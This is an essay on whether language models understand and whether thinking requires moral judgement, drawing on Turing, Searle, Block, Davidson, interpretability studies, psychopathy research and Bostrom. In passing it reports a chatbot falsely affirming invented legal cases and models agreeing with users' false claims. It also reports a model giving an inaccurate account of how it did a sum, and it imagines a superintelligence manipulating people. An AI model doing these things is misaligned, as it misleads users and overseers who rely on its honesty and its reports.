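Rafiee and Sutton class language models among the systems that neither think nor understand, arguing that they imitate human text and can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal. That claim needs testing, since a model might learn from human text how to check an answer as well as how to produce one. Their stronger argument uses an example from other researchers. A system that has only learned the usual sequence of a traffic light can predict which colour comes next, but it has no other knowledge to use when the light breaks. Handling the broken light is a good test of understanding, though a system might pass it without having any needs.

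Self-preservation is also an odd source for many of the standards we care about. It explains why food matters to us much better than it explains why "0 = 1" is false. A hunger striker who acts against her body's needs for a cause may understand both perfectly well. Rewarding the delivery robot for keeping its battery charged would give it something to maintain, but wouldn't teach it any more about parcels. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and mention battery state, intact hardware and learned competence as possibilities.

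### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models trained on human preferences cannot be governed by norms at all, moral or otherwise. The argument concerns how such systems work, not whether they are conscious. Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit justifies crossing them. It must also have a mechanism that stops it when it is about to cross one, and this mechanism must not itself work by weighing pros and cons. For example, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other should stop relying on them, even if the autopilot's calculations seem to be going well.

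Training on preferences combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. Sarma gives an example in which accuracy adds 100 points and user satisfaction adds 10. Such a system will give up accuracy whenever doing so brings 101 extra points of satisfaction. It also never really stops, because it always goes on to produce the highest-scoring output. Sarma's main illustration is a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked whether the cases were real, it answered that they were.

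The arithmetic works only if satisfaction can add 101 points. If it can add at most 50, the system will never give up accuracy to get it. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference rather than a boundary. But such a preference could lead to exactly the same conduct as a boundary, and Sarma accepts that outside observation can rule out a real boundary but cannot confirm one.

The demand for absolute boundaries is also too strong as a test of understanding, though Sarma doesn't propose it as one. An accountant who would falsify the books for a large enough bribe lacks integrity, but she still understands bookkeeping.

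### Evolution and upbringing

An obvious reply to both objections is that human standards come from outside too. Natural selection gave us pain and a taste for sugar, and our parents and teachers taught us manners and long division. Turing himself compared natural selection to the judgement of the experimenter who decides which child machines to keep. If a standard from outside can't support understanding, then we don't seem to understand anything either.

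That defeats an argument from origins alone. But enactivists can answer that an organism's standards are its own now, wherever they came from, because it dies if it fails to meet them. They might add that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no aims to impose. Falk argues in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* that evolution, though not itself purposive, explains how natural feedback systems arise.

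The second answer doesn't work for upbringing, because parents do have aims. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin may come to love music, and the standards she plays by are then her own, even if her parents planned it. They are hers partly because she can weigh them against other things she cares about and give them up. The delivery robot's learning rule doesn't allow this, because it revises the value of the corridor but never the reward. A language model can at least write criticisms of the standards its developers trained into it, though this doesn't settle whether its preferences are stable enough to count as its own.

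Sarma anticipates the objection that evolution shaped the human brain, and replies that selection does not govern everything the brain does. The brain's mechanisms spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but they now follow their own rules, and parts of the brain can override others. Sarma argues that in a language model, maximising an objective determines every step.

That contrast is doubtful. The reward model is normally absent when someone uses the finished language model, whose parameters were fixed in training. Reward shaped those parameters much as selection shaped the brain. We can still describe the process as maximising something, but Sarma warns, in discussing a theory of the brain, that the language of optimisation is flexible enough to describe any behaviour. The warning applies equally to language models. The impossibility proof therefore fails, but this doesn't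 show that language models respond to norms, and Sarma's examples of models that agree with users' false statements are evidence that they often don't.

The reply therefore shows that outside origins don't prevent a system from having standards of its own, but not that any present system has them. Having them may matter less for understanding than the objections imply. A tax adviser may thoroughly understand rules that a legislature wrote while thinking them foolish. Most standards of correctness that people apply are also not their own. Whether an insurance policy covers burst pipes depends on what the policy says, whatever its reader needs or wants.

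## The view that coherent answers are enough to show understanding

A tax adviser can show that she understands a set of rules by answering questions about them, including ones she has never been asked before. We judge students, job applicants and expert witnesses in much the same way. The view that coherent answers are enough holds that we should judge machines this way too, without first asking where a machine's standards came from or whether it cares about them.

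### Turing's oral examination

Turing defended this view in reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon. Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that we already use oral examinations to find out whether someone really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and an examiner who asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets it to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers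 that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate can't rely on a prepared script. The answers also draw on several kinds of knowledge, including metre, what people find flattering, and a novel. A student who had memorised a commentary on the poem might be able to answer the first question, but probably not the one about Christmas.

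Turing argues that if we refuse to credit a machine with thought until we can be that machine, the same standard would stop us from crediting anyone but ourselves. In practice we follow what he calls the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expects most critics to accept his test rather than doubt that other people think. He doesn't claim that coherent answers prove that the machine feels anything. A critic could reply that we know other people have brains and upbringings like our own, which gives us grounds for thinking they understand even before they speak. Turing is right that we can't demand certainty, but it doesn't follow that an answer from a machine is as good evidence as the same answer from a person.

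### Understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the idea that understanding is an inner event that accompanies our words. Someone who suddenly sees how to continue a series of numbers may think of a formula or feel relief, but so may someone who then gets the series wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises Wittgenstein's alternative as the view that understanding is a capacity, which people exhibit by taking part competently in practices that have norms. On this view, an examiner who hears good answers is observing the capacity itself rather than looking for signs of something hidden.

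An examination can test only part of an ability. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. A machine or a person could also answer a hundred questions well and go badly wrong on the next, so this is a reason to keep asking questions rather than to distrust machines in particular.

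Daniel Dennett defended a bolder version of the view. He pointed out that we can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it is rational and working out what it should believe and want, a method he called the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's move by tracing its circuits, but we can often do it by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett argued that to have beliefs just is to be something whose widely varied behaviour this method reliably predicts.

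This criterion is stricter than asking whether answers sound sensible. If the insurance assistant knows that the policy covers burst pipes, we should be able to predict that it will tell a customer so and object to a letter saying the opposite. If it does only one of these, the prediction fails, which somewhat weakens the claim that it knows. The criterion also allows for degrees. Dennett was willing to ascribe a few very minimal beliefs to a thermostat because doing so lets us predict its behavior, though we hardly need the method there.

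### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

For Turing's examination to work, coherent answers need only be *evidence* of understanding. Under Dennett's criterion, the right pattern of behaviour *constitutes* belief, so nothing more is needed. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, treats Turing's game as a test of how a system uses language. He takes that use as evidence that the system understands language, and that understanding as evidence that it thinks.

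Rapaport also sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
- Current language models pass it.
- Current language models are "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability without reference to meaning, and do not think.

There is some evidence that language models pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran a five-minute version of Turing's game. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%, so the test partly measured acting. Someone who treats passing as evidence of thinking, not proof, can accept this result and still believe that the models don't think.

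Coherent answers are strong evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would be unlikely to give them. Suppose that a student who understands a subject has a 95% chance of passing an oral examination, and one who has only memorised the textbook has a 5% chance. If we initially think the two equally likely, a pass should make us 95% confident that the student understands. But if the memoriser has also seen years of past papers and has an 80% chance of passing, a pass should make us only about 54% confident. Language models have in effect seen an enormous number of past papers, including Turing's questions about the sonnet. An examiner therefore has to ask about something new, such as a poem she wrote that morning.

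### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could pass any such examination without understanding anything. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's interview, Haugeland describes the kind of system Searle had in mind. It takes in and sends out Chinese sentences, using a store of common knowledge written in Chinese, rules for choosing which sentences to send out, and a processor that follows the rules. If the rules were in English, Searle could do the processor's job himself. He could sit in a room, match one set of shapes with another, and send out excellent answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he would be running one without understanding Chinese.

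Haugeland agrees that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese but calls this "quite beside the point". The candidate for understanding was the whole system, and nobody thought that the processor, the part Searle plays, would understand by itself. Similarly, no single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Rapaport answers the related charge that a language model only strings words together by pointing out that what humans do "at bottom" is fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this somehow produces meaning.

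Searle replied by imagining that he had memorised the rules and the store of knowledge, left the room, and did all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can reply that his head would contain two systems that hardly communicate. If we asked him in English where he grew up, he might say Denver. If we asked in Chinese, he might describe a childhood in Chengdu without knowing he had done so. We would expect this if two separate bodies of knowledge produced the answers, but it doesn't settle whether the Chinese one amounts to understanding.

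The Chinese room also leads us to imagine far too small an operation. A language model with 100 billion parameters typically needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one piece of a word. At one per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years. The argument relies on our feeling that nothing in the room could understand, and that feeling comes from picturing a man with a rule book, though Searle could fairly reply that adding more steps doesn't obviously add meaning. The Chinese room gives us a good reason to be careful about what we credit with understanding, but a much weaker reason to deny that the whole system understands.

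### A table of every reply

The whole-system reply is much less tempting for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to some length. The machine finds an entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be as good as its programmers could make them, though it would only be looking them up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are. Turing had mentioned a simpler machine, which contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and assumed that follow-up questions would expose it. Block's machine would have stored replies to those questions too.

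Nobody could build it. If the examiner uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words and each question is 20 words long, the number of possible first questions is:

10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80

A table of every possible 20-word turn, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^80 entries, which is about the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The examiner speaks four times in Turing's dialogue, and four turns of this length would need 10^320 entries. Most of these word strings are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. If only 100 words could sensibly come next at each point, a single turn would need 100^20 = 10^40 entries.

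The table's physical impossibility is no defense of the claim that coherent answers constitute understanding. If they did, anything that gave coherent answers would understand, including a machine too big for our universe. Few people find it believable that the table understands, though one could accept that conclusion. A more natural response is that the understanding belonged to the programmers, who had to work out a sensible reply to each question in advance. That seems right, but anyone who gives this response accepts Block's point, because they are considering how the answers were produced as well as whether they are coherent.

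The impossibility of building the table does support the claim that coherent answers are *evidence* of understanding. If no real machine could contain the table, a real machine that copes with unexpected questions must be doing something other than looking up answers in it. Turing's figures for the computer at Manchester show that a small machine can have more possible states than anyone could list. It stored about 165,000 binary digits, which gave it about 10^50,000 possible states. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 binary digits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 binary digits, far too few for even the smaller table, so it has to exploit regularities in language and in what people write about.

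Some regularities are shallow, though. The insurance assistant might answer a question about burst pipes correctly without using the customer's policy, because most home policies cover them. An examiner could check by giving it an unusual policy that excludes burst pipes. The size of Block's table rules out a model that looks up every reply, but not one that relies on shortcuts like this.

### What a conversation leaves out

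Davidson argues that Turing's test hides some of the evidence an examiner needs. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he simplifies the test by removing the human competitor, so that the examiner has to decide only whether a single object thinks. He does this because a contest depends too much on tricks and on how clever the person is, and because an object might think even if an examiner could easily tell it from a person. Davidson accepts that if the object gives sensible answers in English, this is no accident and thought must be responsible for them. But the thought might be the programmer's, since the programmer may know how the words connect to the world and have given the machine only the connections between words.

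To find out whether a machine understands, an examiner has to see it respond to things that both of them can observe. Davidson therefore objects that Turing lets the examiner see too little of the machine's outward behavior, not that Turing judges the machine from outside.

Engineers could build a machine with sensors that prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson sees no reason to think it would mean anything by this if it had no history with dogs. He compares it to someone who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person sees a dog and calls it a "dog", he is making a mistake, because his word means cogs. In a companion essay, Davidson imagines lightning striking a rotten log and producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends, but Davidson holds that it would have no thoughts, because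 it has no past. Many people find this hard to accept, since the copy could presumably find its way to his house and hold an ordinary conversation.

Davidson doesn't rule out thinking machines. He says that a computer of his day that gave the departure time of a flight from Turin didn't know when the flight left, because it didn't know what a flight was or where Turin is. A current language model can discuss both at length, so its range of topics is no longer the problem. It has never taken a flight or visited Turin, but its words are connected to both through the writing of people who have. We learn many words this way too. Someone who has never seen a squid can think about squid because other people have seen them. Still, she has touched wet and slippery things, whereas a model trained only on text relies on other people's experience for all its words. It is unclear whether an entire vocabulary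 can get its meaning this way.

The problem is also more serious for some subjects than for others. An insurance policy is a text the assistant can read, so what it writes about clause 4 can depend directly on clause 4, even if all its information about water and pipes is second-hand. Many current systems also process images and operate software, so an examiner can watch how a system's answers change with things that both the examiner and the system can access. That supplies part of what Davidson thought was missing, though probably not the kind of history he wanted.

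### Making moves without a standing

Fenoglio argues that we look for understanding in the wrong place when we look for it in the model. The argument combines Wittgenstein with the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others can ask for your reasons, and they keep track of what you are committed to and entitled to say. Language models make moves in this practice without having a standing in it. Fenoglio gives three conditions that define the asymmetry:

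- The person who receives an output enforces the standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows.
- An output counts for something only if people take it up.

If the assistant writes that the policy excludes burst pipes, the sentence is wrong, but on this view the assistant hasn't made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

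No answers, however good, could give a model this kind of standing. Fenoglio accepts this and says it is intentional, because the criterion concerns a model's position among people rather than its behaviour. A more capable model would only make us more likely to forget the asymmetry. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

But a person's understanding can differ from their standing, which was also the problem with treating caring as a social status. A speechwriter takes on none of the commitments in a minister's speech and may understand them better than the minister does. Fenoglio could reply that the speechwriter learned what she knows as a participant who had to answer to others. That is true, but it shows at most how people come to understand, not that understanding is itself a standing. The argument is more convincing about who has to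 answer for a dishonest letter than about whether its writer understood it.

### Looking inside the model

If Block is right that it matters how a system produces its answers, we should look inside. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised the answers, so it did well on those pairs and badly on the rest. Much later in training it began to get the others right too, and the researchers found that it had developed a method based on sines and cosines that works for any pair. Early on, the network worked like a small version of Block's table. Its answers to the training pairs were just as good then as later, so the researchers could tell the difference only by testing it on new pairs or looking inside.

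Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a representation of Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore gone through an intermediate step instead of just associating "Dallas" with "Austin". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, possible rhymes became active before it began the second line, and changing them changed the line. Turing's examiner was trying to find out something similar by asking why the sonnet used the word "summer".

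The same research gives a reason not to rely on questions alone. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. That explanation would have satisfied an examiner, but it didn't describe what the model had done. The example shows that a coherent explanation can be a poor guide to the process behind an answer. It doesn't show that the model failed to understand addition, since people also misdescribe how they reach their answers. In a later experiment, which Fenoglio summarises, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models and tested whether the models could report them. They sometimes could, but very unreliably.

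Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from findings like these that the models have forms of understanding, such as grasping a principle that connects many facts. But they also find that models use many mechanisms side by side, some of them shallow. A model may use a general method for one kind of question and rely on memorised cases for another.

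Fenoglio objects that all such findings are about causes, and no fact about causes can establish a standing among people. This objection follows from Fenoglio's criterion, and someone who rejects that criterion has no reason to discount the findings. The findings are better evidence than answers alone because they can distinguish between two systems that give the same answers.

### Changes of mind

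Some prominent sceptics have become more willing to credit machines with thought. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported asking GPT-3, an early language model, for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. He concluded from such answers that the model had no idea what it was talking about. A year later, after seeing what newer models could do, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. In effect, he relied on machines' answers both when he dismissed GPT-3 and when he came to doubt his dismissal of machines in general.

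The German philosopher Markus Gabriel goes further and now holds that language models think without being conscious, according to Jelinek in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*. Gabriel argues that some models are instances of what they model, as a model aircraft is still an aircraft. Jelinek reports that Gabriel used to argue that a model of thinking is no more thinking than a map is a territory, and that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, a position he now attributes to the "previous Markus". The summary of a 2024 talk by Gabriel and Scheu, in *The New Ethics of AI*, still says that AI may not truly be intelligent as humans are.

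The aircraft example is only partly convincing, because a radio-controlled model flies but a plastic one on a shelf doesn't. Similarly, a computer simulating addition really adds, but one simulating rain doesn't produce rain. To establish which of these thinking resembles, Gabriel would have to show that AI models perform the relevant operations. Studies of their inner workings bear on this more directly than the aircraft comparison does.

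Gabriel (2026) makes a different argument in a newspaper extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*. He quotes Block's remark at a 2025 workshop that language models are "autocomplete functions on steroids", and replies that they only began that way. He argues that human language expresses how we feel, what we want and where we go wrong, so a system that finds patterns in it finds patterns in our lives. He concludes that AI systems "know" (his quotation marks) us better than all psychotherapists, social scientists and neuroscientists put together. But a diary can also reveal more about its writer than she realises without understanding anything. Gabriel needs to show that a model uses these patterns in a way that amounts to understanding, not just that its training text contains them.

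It is also unclear what Watson thinks does the thinking. His *Die Superintelligenz ist schon hier* says that artificial intelligence arises in the exchange between human and machine, not in the server room. This extends the whole-system reply to the Chinese room by making the user part of the system. If he is right, a coherent answer may be evidence that the human and machine together understand, but we would still have to ask how much the machine contributed.

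### Why none of these tests asks about morals

None of the tests described by Turing, Searle and Davidson requires a question about right and wrong. Turing's examiner asks about a sonnet, Searle's room answers in Chinese, and Davidson's machine identifies dogs. Turing says that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, so an examiner could ask about right and wrong, but the test treats no field as more important than the others.

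The omission of morality is mostly deliberate, because the arguments are about what it takes to understand anything at all and so shouldn't depend on the subject. If the people outside the Chinese room asked only about ethics, Searle would still be matching shapes, and the reply that the whole system understands would be no stronger or weaker. Block's programmers could fill their table with wise moral advice, and the machine would still be looking up its answers. Someone who thinks moral judgement is necessary for *all* understanding therefore can't just object that these tests leave it out. She would have to explain why a candidate who answers well about metre, Christmas and squid, and whose inner workings look right, still understands none of them.

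Turing's dialogue requires more evaluation than it seems to. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do "as well or better", and the machine has to know that people don't want to be compared to winter. A longer examination would soon raise moral questions too. Mr Pickwick goes to prison because he refuses to pay damages he considers unjust. A candidate who couldn't explain this would have missed an important part of the novel, as would one who had never heard of Christmas.

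But to explain why Pickwick thinks paying would be wrong, a candidate only needs to understand his moral reasons, not share them or have any of its own. A cynical lawyer could give a perfect answer. The same problem affects Gabriel's claim, in Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, that the moral judgements of an ordinary AI system are better than those of many people. Even if its answers are better, the system might produce them without any moral reasoning. To test for moral judgement, an examiner would have to find out why the candidate gave its answer and whether it would act on that answer when nobody was asking.

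## Whether a thinker can lack moral judgement

The claim that thought requires moral judgement is false if even one thinker lacks it. Many philosophers have thought that psychopaths are such thinkers, because they can be intelligent and articulate while seeming unable to tell right from wrong.

### What psychopathic offenders know

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that scores traits such as lack of guilt, lack of empathy and pathological lying. The maximum score is 40, and the usual threshold is 30. The checklist draws on the work of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 compared a psychopathic patient to a colour-blind man who repeats other people's words without realising what he is missing.

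James Blair tested this idea in 1995 using a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel had developed for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the task. A child hears about someone who hits a classmate and someone who talks in class without raising a hand. The experimenter asks whether each act is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By age four, most children say hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine.

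Blair tested whether ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter, distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. The non-psychopathic group did, as most adults do, but the psychopathic group did not. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Neil Levy argued that, to a psychopath, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking.

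The details fit this conclusion poorly. Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten psychopathic offenders failed. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The errors were also the opposite of what Blair expected. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and Blame* that the offenders tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, even with permission.

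A shop assistant who rejects every banknote may be unable to recognise forgeries, or she may recognise them but fear losing her job if she lets one through. Similarly, offenders in a secure hospital might condemn everything to look as moral as possible, whether or not they can see the difference.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half the acts on a list were ones people regard as wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the offenders to identify that half, so they could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders chose, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

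This test also has a weakness, because an offender could sort the acts correctly by asking himself what most people think, without judging any of them wrong himself. Aharoni and colleagues rightly conclude only that there isn't enough evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

Sackris's claim that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception" is too strong, because Blair found a similar pattern in 1997 in children with psychopathic tendencies. But research using other tasks also suggests that any deficit is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used either dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, or questions about which reasons matter most in a moral problem. The overall correlation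 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14. If we divided people into a more psychopathic half and a less psychopathic half, roughly 54% of the first and 46% of the second would give answers more unusual than the median. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Even 0.14 may overstate the deficit. Marshall and colleagues treated it as unusual to be willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but a utilitarian philosopher would give the same answer after careful moral reasoning. But many participants were students or members of the public with somewhat psychopathic traits, so we may learn little from them about the most severe cases. An average also can't rule out that a few people lack moral judgement altogether, and one such person would refute the necessity claim.

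### Is there a separate moral faculty?

Sackris thinks psychologists have failed to find this deficit because there is no separate faculty of moral judgement to damage. Brain-imaging researchers have linked psychopathy to many regions, and their results often conflict. Sackris argues that people use the same general abilities to judge moral questions as to judge anything else, so it makes little sense to suppose that someone could lose only the ability to judge moral questions. A general lack of emotion would not explain such a loss either, because someone without likes and dislikes would also struggle to choose food or clothes.

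If this is right, it supports the necessity claim a little, because anyone with ordinary powers of judgement would already have most of what moral judgement requires. But general abilities aren't enough without information about the subject. A person can reason very well and know nothing about chess, even though the brain has no separate faculty for chess. Similarly, someone who barely noticed other people's suffering might miss much of what matters in morality.

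There is some evidence of a selective gap like this. In another study from 1997, Blair and colleagues measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic offenders to pictures. The offenders reacted less than the comparison group to crying faces, but about as much to threatening pictures, such as a snake, and to neutral ones. The sample was again small, and someone who reacts weakly to a crying face may still see that cruelty is wrong.

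In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) criticises the science behind the psychopathy diagnosis and argues that the legal system has misused it. If the diagnostic checklist mostly groups together people who have done terrible things for different reasons, there may be no single answer to whether psychopaths have moral judgement.

### Knowing without caring

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser proposed in 2010 that psychopathic people know what is wrong but don't care, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. In *High Levels of Psychopathic Traits Alters Moral Choice but Not Moral Judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues tried to separate knowing from caring by asking 102 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about the same dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they *would* sacrifice someone for a greater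 benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers in which some judged whether they personally found an action acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. So the idea that people with these traits know right from wrong but don't care may describe some of them well and others only partly.

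We can assess the necessity claim without settling whether psychopathic people lack moral judgement. They plan, argue, tell convincing lies and remember which lies they told. If any of them lack moral judgement, thought doesn't require it. If they all have it, they still show that someone can think without being moved by morality, but they aren't counterexamples to the claim. The view of Chomsky and colleagues is compatible with this second possibility, because it requires only that an intelligent being be *capable* of moral thinking.

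### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who lost part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. This region is low in the front of the brain, above the eyes. Elliot still had above-average intelligence. He could think of several ways to handle a social problem, predict their consequences and reason normally about moral dilemmas. But he could no longer manage his working day and lost his job, and he went bankrupt after putting his savings into a business with a disreputable partner.

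In 1994 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game that reproduces this kind of difficulty in the laboratory. The player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the decks work out like this:

| Decks | Winnings | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

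Healthy players usually start by trying all the decks and then move towards the good ones, C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the bad decks, A and B. In a 1997 follow-up study, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never developed this response. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings mark some options as dangerous, and that people who lack these signals can reason about a choice without being guided by their conclusions.

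Later experiments weakened this explanation. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players in more detail and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to favour them. If so, there is less need to suppose that unconscious feelings guide them. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that decks A and B pay well for the first few cards, so players have to form a preference and then reverse it. When the cards were rearranged so that heavy losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have struggled with the original game because they had trouble reversing a preference, rather than weighing risks. Healthy players also vary a lot, and many keep choosing deck B, where penalties are large but rare.

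Other evidence suggests that the damage affects evaluation itself. Fellows and Farah (2007) asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people, with no risk involved. Patients with ventromedial damage had circular preferences, like those of the shopper with the three coats, more often than healthy people did. Their preferences were somewhat less orderly than other people's but not random, and nobody had trouble recognising that the patients were thinking.

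These studies support a link between evaluation and sensible decisions, but not between morality and thought, because taking too many cards from deck A isn't morally wrong, and Elliot reasoned normally about moral dilemmas.

Two patients who suffered prefrontal damage as babies come closer to being counterexamples. Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999 that as adults both had roughly normal intelligence, but stole, lied and showed little remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, and tended to treat avoiding punishment as the main consideration. People may need normal emotional responses to *learn* morality, even if they can keep what they have learned after losing those responses. But there were only two patients, and their moral reasoning was immature rather than absent.

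### The amoralist

Since real cases are messy, philosophers often discuss an imaginary person, the amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong but is not moved at all. Suppose an insurance manager says, "It would be wrong to refuse this claim," and then refuses it. The wrongness of the act gives her no reluctance, so she isn't weak-willed or conflicted.

Philosophers called internalists think no such person can exist, because a sincere moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it, at least to some degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the manager is insincere or is using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean only what other people call wrong. Michael Smith compares her to someone blind from birth who uses a machine to name colours. We might doubt that such a person really judges a tomato to be red, even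 if they always give the right answer.

The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because many people think the experience the blind man lacks is part of understanding red, while it's less clear that being moved to act is part of understanding wrongness. Depression is also a problem for internalists. A woman who has cared for her sick neighbour for years may become so depressed that she feels no inclination to go, while still believing that she ought to. It would be strange to say that she stopped understanding the word "ought" when she became ill. Internalists can reply that moral judgement motivates people only when they are psychologically healthy or fully rational, but then an unhealthy or irrational amoralist is possible.

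The inverted-commas reply is also a problem for anyone who thinks moral judgement is necessary for thought. If the manager only reports what others call wrong, she makes no moral judgements of her own. But she still reads policies, estimates legal costs and predicts what will anger her customers, so she would be a thinker without moral judgement, which the necessity claim rules out. Similarly, when an anthropologist records the taboos of a religion she doesn't share, she only reports what others call wrong, but she is clearly thinking.

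A defender could say that the manager still has the *capacity* for moral judgement. Most people who behave like her probably do. But the inverted-commas reply gives no reason to think that everyone must have it, and some internalists say psychopaths can't make real moral judgements. Victor Kumar holds the intermediate view that psychopaths have a partial grasp of moral concepts and make "proto" moral judgements. This would make them weaker counterexamples, but it wouldn't explain why thinking about card games or insurance requires a partial grasp of moral concepts.

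### The orthogonality thesis

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible.

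It is easy to see why someone would believe this about a planning program. Suppose a program predicts that if the company refuses a valid £8,000 claim, there is a 90% chance that the customer will give up and a 10% chance that she will sue, win the £8,000 and cost the company a further £20,000. If its goal is to save money, refusing beats paying by:

0.9 × £8,000 − 0.1 × £20,000 = £5,200

If the program's goal is for customers to get what they are owed, paying the customer is better, because refusing gives her only a 10% chance of getting the money. The program can use the same predictions for either goal, and it couldn't learn which goal to have by improving them.

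The example shows only that goals and predictions *can* be separate. Training may tie them together in practice, and some language models' values change widely after narrow training. The thesis also has limited bearing on moral judgement. A paperclip maker clever enough to manipulate people would need to know what they consider wrong, and might know more about ethics than any philosopher. It would then be an amoralist, able to judge what is wrong but unmoved by that judgement.

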